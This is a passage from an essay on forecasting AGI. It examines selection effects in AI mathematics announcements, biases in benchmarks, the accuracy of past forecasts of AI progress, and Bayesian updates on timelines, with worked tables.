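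But suppose the lab tried n problems and would have announced a success if it had at least one. The likelihood ratio is then

(1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.99^n),

which falls towards 1 as n grows:

| Problems tried | Chance of an announcement if strong | If weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 6.8 | 87% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 2.5 | 72% |
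| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

After 500 attempts, even a weak model would almost certainly have solved something, so the announcement is nearly worthless as evidence.

The forecaster usually doesn't know n, so they should average each of the two chances over the values of n they consider possible, then divide one average by the other. With equal weights on the five rows of the table, this gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Averaging the five ratios directly would give 4.4, which is too high because a lab that tried many problems is more likely to have something to announce.

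A full count of successes and attempts is much more informative than an announcement, and it can reverse the conclusion. If the lab reports exactly one success in 100 attempts, the evidence favours a weak model over a strong one by more than 1,200 to one. Ten successes in 100 would favour a strong model by nearly two million to one.

### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. As 80,000 Hours pointed out in July, OpenAI didn't disclose how much compute it had used on other open problems. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours therefore couldn't tell how impressed to be, and left his AGI forecast unchanged. The problem was also unusual because most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried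 to disprove it. One had started on the same approach but gave up because it was laborious and might not have worked.

Over the summer, AI's successes in mathematics came mostly on questions posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that answers to these questions had been AI's greatest results in the field, and that mathematicians were trying to work out what made the questions special. In early September a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it had at that point. If so, its success rate was about 2%, which gives a very different impression from ten solutions reported without the number of attempts.

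OpenAI was more forthcoming in October, when it published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). The papers therefore report solutions or progress on about 9.3% of the problems. Full solutions cover about 6%, since Leech, Fraser and Grietzer put them at 63% of the 372 in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

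A success rate can also hide repeated attempts at the same problem, but there were probably few here. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The 9.3% success rate would be excellent evidence if somebody else had drawn the 4,000 problems at random from a larger collection. But OpenAI chose them, and the choice matters a great deal. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%, nearly five times as high. Without knowing how the two sets of problems differed, nobody can say whether the 9.3% is low because the problems were harder.

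The rate also leaves out the effort behind the most striking result. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said it didn't use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues infer that the proof needed far more than three hours of compute. They also found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

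Outsiders couldn't settle these questions by repeating the experiment, because OpenAI hadn't released the model. A group of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, had objected to this practice in September. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

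Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. This is one success, like the May result, but selection weakens it much less. Mathematicians had singled out the problem long before anyone at Anthropic tried it, and a weak model would have had almost no chance. If the weak model in the earlier example solved one problem in 100,000 instead of one in 100, an announcement after 500 attempts would still favour a strong model by 200 to one. The number of hidden failures therefore matters most for successes that a mediocre system might achieve by luck. Separately, because Alpöge worked with the models, the proof is evidence about what Claude can do with an expert's help.

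### A list that nobody at the labs chose

The best evidence from the year starts with a list of problems rather than successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians resolved fewer of them between 1992 and 2025, with a record of four in a single year, than the 32 that were resolved in six months of the recent period. The recent pace was therefore more than 60 times the earlier average.

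Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic picked those 100 problems. The 68 that remain open count against AI whether or not companies disclose failing on them, so secrecy about failed attempts can't inflate the result. The ranking is also based on mentions in papers, which have little to do with whether a problem suits AI. It could still be biased if it counts papers published after the results came out, because solving a problem would then raise its rank.

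The count is also evidence against the suspicion, prompted by the May result, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was 21%.

Nobody can tell from such a list how much compute each solution took or how much people helped. The list also covers only mathematics, a field selected for its success. AI's mathematics gets so much attention in 2026 because it went well. If AI had instead learned to run cafés at a profit while failing at proofs, people would be paying attention to the cafés. A forecaster who treats the most successful field as typical makes the same mistake as one who treats the announced success as typical, and choosing the 100 problems more carefully can't correct it.

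Mathematics is probably unrepresentative, because its problems are exactly stated and a computer can check the proofs. In July, Wiblin had already decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch its performance at messy work instead. For someone with that expectation, the 32 solutions are barely evidence about AGI, because they were likely whether or not AGI is coming soon. Suppose a forecaster would have given such a year in mathematics a 90% chance if AGI is coming by 2036 and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, even though the evidence that AI has become good at mathematics is overwhelming. Someone who had expected hard mathematics to require the same abilities as running a company should update more.

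### What makes progress look faster

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade, because human judges are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning also works best on those tasks, so companies can improve their models fastest at the things that are easiest to measure. Measured progress will therefore be faster than unmeasured progress, even if everyone involved is honest. 80,000 Hours reports that METR and many others have observed that the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest is how much feedback a model gets on whether it is succeeding. Programming has also had extra attention, because programmers are well paid and because AI companies want to automate their own research.

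Contamination is a cruder problem, in which a model can score well on a test by recalling questions and answers that were in its training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes documented evidence of this across widely used benchmarks. Open mathematical problems avoid it because there was no answer to leak. They do reward wide reading, though. For example, all the ingredients of the unit-distance result were somewhere in the mathematical literature.

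Letting a model try several times and reporting the best attempt also raises its score. A model that succeeds on half of its tries has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 6% chance of succeeding all four times.

Choosing which part of a trend to quote has a similar effect. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours reported these growth rates for revenue, each converted to a full year:

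| Company and period | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, last six months | 8-fold |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, last three months | 17-fold |
| Anthropic, last five and a half months | 85-fold |
| Anthropic, last three months | 116-fold |

None of these growth rates is wrong, but quoting only the fastest after comparing several companies and periods is selective. If Anthropic's trend continued, its revenue would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028.

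### What makes progress look slower

Stories of AI failures also spread, often because they are funny. Staff at the Stockholm café keep a "shelf of shame" for the odd things that Mona, its AI manager, has ordered. Wiblin read the list and thought everything on it was a perfectly reasonable purchase.

Some benchmarks are deliberately designed so that AI models do badly. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions, on which people with a high-school education outperformed the leading models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable has since scored 81.9%, and the benchmark's site has struck out its statement that people beat every model tested. Because such a test is chosen for being one that models lose, their initial loss is weak evidence about AI's limits, and the speed at which they catch up is better evidence.

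The most careful test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam*, which came from Google in November 2026. It has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected widely shared social-media posts about AI's silly mistakes, then wrote new questions to test the same skills. They included a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd.

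A filter like that can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose models err once in a thousand tries on 95% of everyday questions and once in five tries on the other 5%. Their overall error rate is 1.1%. If a test keeps only the questions that at least one of five such models gets wrong in four tries each, the same models' error rate on that test is 14.5%. So scores on *Humanity's First Exam* probably understate how well AI handles simple questions in general.

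The top five models still did well on it, answering between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But the test was meant to compare a model's best performance with its consistent performance, so Kelly and colleagues arranged the prompts in families of four close variants. When models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent tries at 97% each would all succeed only 89% of the time.

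The contrast is much greater for weaker models. Across twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, but from 18.6% to 92.4% when models had to succeed consistently. Best-of-several scores therefore hid nearly all the difference between a model that someone could leave alone with a simple task and one that needed constant checking. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer thinking helped far less with perception than with text.

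These failures show that the models don't yet meet Davidson's definition of AGI, but they are less useful for judging how far away AGI is. As models improve, people will look for new failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company launched the benchmark with a public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the best models still fail. A good enough search will turn up embarrassing mistakes for as long as any exist.

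Replacing old tests also hides progress. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so highly that there is little room for improvement. Researchers then move on to harder tests, on which scores are low again. A forecaster who looks only at the newest tests will therefore miss how much AI has improved. Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids this problem by putting old and new tests on one scale.

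A low score can reflect a change unrelated to ability. Some recent models have earned less in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, where ruthless tactics are profitable, because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

### Evidence that is hard to select

Evidence is hard to cherry-pick when someone outside the labs chose the target before anyone knew the result, and when failures are as visible as successes. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) partly meets this standard. Language models rank the problems by comparing the importance of pairs, and each dated edition keeps its rankings after problems are solved. Leech and colleagues counted apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems in OpenAI's October release. The current edition is dated 6 October, the same day as the release, so it is better suited to judging later results.

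Left to Solve is a public collection of 57,410 open problems. Anyone can set an AI agent to work on one, and the site uses a proof checker to decide whether the agent has succeeded. A "graveyard" lists every attempt handed back and why. An agent's owner can still give up without telling anyone, but the graveyard shows many of the failures that a company's announcement would leave out.

For ordinary benchmarks, Sarma and colleagues recommend test sets with strict access controls, questions that change every month, and evaluators who don't work for the leading AI companies. *Humanity's First Exam* partly follows the first recommendation, since its makers published only about 20% of the prompts. These measures reduce contamination, but companies can still train their models on similar tasks.

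AI companies have less control over their revenue than over test scores, because customers decide what the work is worth to them. Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, which 80,000 Hours regards as refuting the claim that AI is useless. But customers buy AI for the work it already does well, so their spending is little guide to the jobs they still give to people.

To learn about AGI, forecasters would need something like djbinder's list, but covering work in general. Someone could draw 100 jobs at random from an official register of occupations, fix the list now, and report every year how many AI can do from start to finish at no more than a person's wage. Jobs would have to stay on the list whether AI proved hopeless at them or mastered them within a month. OpenAI's GDPval doesn't do this, because it tests well-specified tasks and not whole jobs.

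Wiblin says that an AI-run shop that made a profit and competed respectably with human managers would update him a lot towards AGI being close. The size of that update should depend on how many such shops people had tried. A single profitable shop would be remarkable among the two that Andon Labs has opened, but could easily be luck among several hundred.

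## How accurate were short-range forecasts of AI progress?

Most people who recorded forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2026 expected less progress than occurred, and their worst misses were in mathematics. Forecasts that AI would soon take over particular jobs have more often been too optimistic. Written forecasts partly solve the selection problem, because nobody can revise a recorded probability after the result is known. But there are few of them, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

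### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four tests. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results:

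| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters began and 50.3% when the question closed. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters were a little unlucky on MATH, since the 50.3% result came out only that day. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution they could enter.

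But those excuses don't explain much. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to forecast performance on MATH in 2026, with no limit on how wide the probability distribution could be. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasters were bold to expect more than 50% by 2025.

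Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they did well. The result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU fell at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). A year of feedback was therefore enough for some forecasters to correct themselves, though Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his numbers, because he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

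### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on other kinds of question. Its organiser has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

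| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

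Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also disagreed about the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in a well-known November 2021 argument over how abruptly AI would progress. Both thought an AI was unlikely to reach gold level by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put the chance that the capability would exist by the end of 2025 above 16%.

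Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed in advance how much credit each outcome would earn them, as Christiano (2022) explains in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano treated his own forecast of an AI winning gold as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, so a gold medal has a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. A commenter objected that one contest shouldn't double anyone's influence. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

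Forecasters with three more years of evidence did much better. Before the 2025 contest, 21 people on Metaculus gave a median date of December 2025 for the related question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024).

### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 show much less bias. Around the start of that year, 421 people completed a survey from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They were an unusually bullish group, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results at the end of the year:

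| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
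| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 24% while the survey was open, which helped some respondents with that forecast. The revenue forecast started from a figure that was several months old. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the start, but it then grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

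Ajeya Cotra, whose compute forecast was the inside-view companion to Davidson's report, came third in this survey. She still overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and expected revenue of only $17 billion.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research by 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By this measure, if a milestone was due after six months and took nine, progress on it was 67% as fast as predicted.

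AI 2027's clearest overestimate was on SWE-benchVerified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. OpenAI's revenue, however, was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

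The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are graded. It is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%. The AI Futures Project averaged by category because seven of the 15 concern compute, which it thought would otherwise count for too much. METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule compared with the trajectory from the underlying model, but at 66% of the expected pace compared with the trajectory that the AI Futures Project had published by mistake. The scenario also describes the course of events that its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they should have expected a pace below 100%.

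### Radiologists and robotaxis

Older forecasts about whole jobs were wrong by much more. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin.

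More recent claims of this kind have also done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were Hinton's prediction, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Even at Amodei's company, Anthropic, the share was only 80% in mid-2026.

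The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about careful forecasters. But the difference between the successes and failures matters for AGI. The Olympiad has six exactly stated problems and a marking scheme. Besides reading scans, a radiologist has to deal with unusual cases, other doctors and legal responsibility, and a self-driving car has to cope with whatever is on the road. Hinton and Musk may have been roughly right about how fast AI would improve at the measurable part of the job but wrong about how much of the job that part made up.

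### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra chose a median of 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours.

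Then in February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With ten months left, Cotra thought it no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026). She didn't put much trust in the 12-hour estimate and gave more weight to the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

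It isn't clear that Cotra needed to revise her forecast so much. METR's longest estimate is still 17.4 hours, which is beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Cotra had allowed for this in January, when she described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely. Her other forecasts were mixed. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169, the level it would reach in early December on the trend for reasoning models. She expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to total $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

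The largest ongoing record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

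That is five years early, but the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two that no model had solved before.

The panel forecast METR's time horizons in April and May 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Nearly all the progress expected over eight months had therefore happened in under three weeks. No later measurement exists, so the experts' forecast hasn't yet been proved too low.

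The largest surprise was again in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, reports that AI appears to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, as early as September 2026. He is more bullish than most of the panel, but had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind.

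Todd also scored his other forecasts. In August 2025 he expected a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He attributes the error partly to hedging. Nobody knew then whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. He thinks only his revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may prove too high. He was right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far.

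The *AI 2027* forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025, then underestimated it this autumn. They read METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI now speeds up AI progress 1.7-fold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Part of this surprise may be due to measurement error, since METR estimated the overall speed-up at about twofold and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

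### How many surprises were there?

Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and this pattern is older than these examples. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts about AI from Metaculus, and Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of compute and of publications. They also overestimated economic measures, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

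But the benchmark errors are far from independent, because the tournament's four AI outcomes all depended on language models getting better at reasoning through text. If the four were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, the geometric mean of those ratios is a fairer measure, and it favours the experts by a little under 3 to 1. The correct ratio is probably much closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

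The direction of the surprise can also change from year to year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved towards later dates because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.6 then all beat expectations. These models came out within a few months of each other and shared many of the same advances, so they too should count as fewer than three separate surprises.

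Forecasting benchmark scores is a fairly narrow skill, and a wrong forecast of a score does not imply a wrong forecast of when AGI arrives. Two people can expect identical scores and disagree by decades about AGI because one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up well, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

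Christiano had said that an AI winning Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. He planned a smaller update if an AI won gold in only some of the years up to 2025 without solving the hardest problems, and that is what happened. The AI systems that reached gold standard in 2025 all failed on problem 6.

### Turning the record into a correction

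Forecasters can correct their own forecasts using the AI Futures Project's pace score, which is the actual pace of progress divided by the predicted pace. Errors in time are easier to compare than errors in percentage points, because benchmark scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Hypermind's forecasters expected the top score on MATH to pass 50% by June 2025, about 46 months away, but it took about ten. Progress on that benchmark was more than four times as fast as they expected, while progress was 0.65 times as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Forecasters should average the logarithms of the pace scores for all their own predictions, including those that expected progress to be too fast, so that twice as fast and half as fast cancel out.

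The average then needs shrinking, since a few related errors could easily be bad luck. Suppose k forecasts have errors with a typical size σ, measured in logarithms, and a correlation ρ with one another. Let τ be the size of lasting bias that seemed plausible beforehand. The share of the average error to treat as lasting bias is

τ²/(τ² + σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k).

A forecaster might find that progress outran ten forecasts by a factor of 2 on average, with σ = 0.7 (a typical error of about twofold) and τ = 0.5. If the errors are independent, the forecaster should keep 84% of the average error and expect future progress to be about 1.8 times as fast as their usual methods suggest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten together are only as informative as 1.8 independent errors, so the forecaster should keep 48% of the average error and expect progress to be about 1.4 times as fast.

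For a forecaster whose AGI dates rest on the same methods, a correction of 1.4 means that the next ten years should contain as much progress as they had expected in fourteen, so their probability of AGI by the end of 2036 becomes their old probability for the end of 2040. If they had given 20% by 2036, with the same hazard every year, it rises to 27%. If half the remaining time depends on abilities that benchmarks don't measure, and those keep improving at the old pace, it rises only to 23%. All these inputs are made up, but I think 23% is more realistic, because a robotaxi forecaster in 2019 could have learned little from image-recognition scores.

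The correction should also apply only once. Someone who has already switched to extrapolating the faster trend, as Todd had by the end of 2025, would count the same errors twice by adding another 1.4. The correction does not apply to Davidson's calendar-year estimate of 2.6%, because that estimate did not include a forecast of what AI would be able to do.

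## How far should the evidence move the estimate?

Progress since 2020 could reasonably raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 10% to a little over a third. That figure is calculated from rough guesses, and it depends heavily on the guess about how likely the same progress would have been if today's methods can't reach AGI on their own.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose one of these is true:

- **Today's methods suffice.** Scaling up and refining them leads to AGI within about ten years.
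- **Another advance is needed.** AGI has to wait for a major discovery that nobody has made yet.
- **AGI is decades away.** So much is missing that it will take many decades.

A forecaster who knows that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, but hasn't looked at what AI can do, gives these hypotheses probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. They then look at the record since 2020, including the day-long programming jobs, the solved mathematical problems and the café that lost money, and estimate how probable a record about this strong was under each hypothesis.

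If today's methods suffice, an even chance seems fair, because AI could also have reached AGI through several slow years followed by fast ones. If another advance is needed, AI might well have stalled before now, so the forecaster says 0.2. If AGI is decades away, an AI that does a professional's day of programming in 2026 is quite a surprise, so they say 0.05. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total gives the posteriors:

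| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods suffice | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 36% |
| Another advance is needed | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 43% |
| AGI is decades away | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 21% |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005 would give the same answer. Compared with the other two hypotheses together, "today's methods suffice" gets a likelihood ratio of 5, which takes its odds from 1 to 9 up to 5 to 9. (The chance of AGI by 2036 is slightly above 36%, because someone might make the missing advance in time. If that has a 6% chance, as in the earlier sketch of a new AI era, it adds under three points.)

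The prior also matters a lot. Davidson's calculation gives between 3% and 5% at the end of 2026. With the same evidence, a forecaster who starts with 4% on today's methods, 30% on another advance and 66% on decades ends up at 18%, half as much.

The next table goes back to the original priors and changes one likelihood at a time:

| What the forecaster changes | Today's methods suffice | Another advance | Decades away |
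|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Today's methods should have done better by now (0.5 becomes 0.25) | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| The record is likelier if another advance is needed (0.2 becomes 0.4) | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| The record is very unlikely if another advance is needed (0.2 becomes 0.05) | 53% | 16% | 32% |
| The record is not so surprising if AGI is decades away (0.05 becomes 0.2) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
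| The record all but rules out decades (0.05 becomes 0.005) | 44% | 53% | 3% |

Evidence that AI progress is real counts mostly against the hypothesis that AGI is decades away. But even if the probability of that hypothesis falls to 3%, the probability that today's methods suffice rises only to 44%, because the probability that another advance is needed rises by the same proportion. Getting past 50% would take evidence that would be very unlikely if another advance were needed. Such evidence is hard to find because models that excel at tasks a program can grade are compatible both with today's methods sufficing and with another advance being needed.

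Hindsight can distort these likelihoods just as it distorts first-trial probabilities, and the forecasts that people recorded in 2021 and 2022 are some protection.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose five benchmarks have each risen sharply. Each had an 80% chance of doing so if today's methods suffice and a 40% chance otherwise, so each rise has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the five ratios gives 32, which would raise a prior of 10% to 78%.

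That is right only if the five results are independent, given each hypothesis. If one better-trained model raised all five scores, they amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is still 2, and the posterior is 18%. In general, the probability of two results A and B under a hypothesis H is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H),

so the forecaster has to ask how likely the second result was *once the first had happened*. A simple model covers the cases in between. With some probability, a single common cause decides all five results together, and otherwise they are independent:

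| Chance of a common cause | Likelihood ratio for all five | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 78% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 46% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 100% | 2 | 18% |

Even a 10% chance that the five results share a common cause removes most of the apparent evidence. If today's methods don't suffice, five separate lucky results are very unlikely, so one shared piece of luck is a better explanation. AI benchmark results clearly have common causes, since Epoch AI can describe each model's results on dozens of tests fairly well with one number.

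Experienced forecasters can also overcount evidence. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo finds it striking that three ways of forecasting an automated coder gave basically the same answer "independently", and he becomes slightly more confident. One starts from METR's time horizons, one from how much AI speeds up programmers, and one from revenue. But all three use the same model of AI development and differ mainly in how they set the capability that an automated coder requires. Kokotajlo also picked the inputs for all three, and according to a note in the update, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between separate models run by people working independently.

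Other people's forecasts overlap in the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They had all seen the same few models, so someone who has already updated on those models shouldn't update again for each forecaster who did the same.

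### Only surprises count

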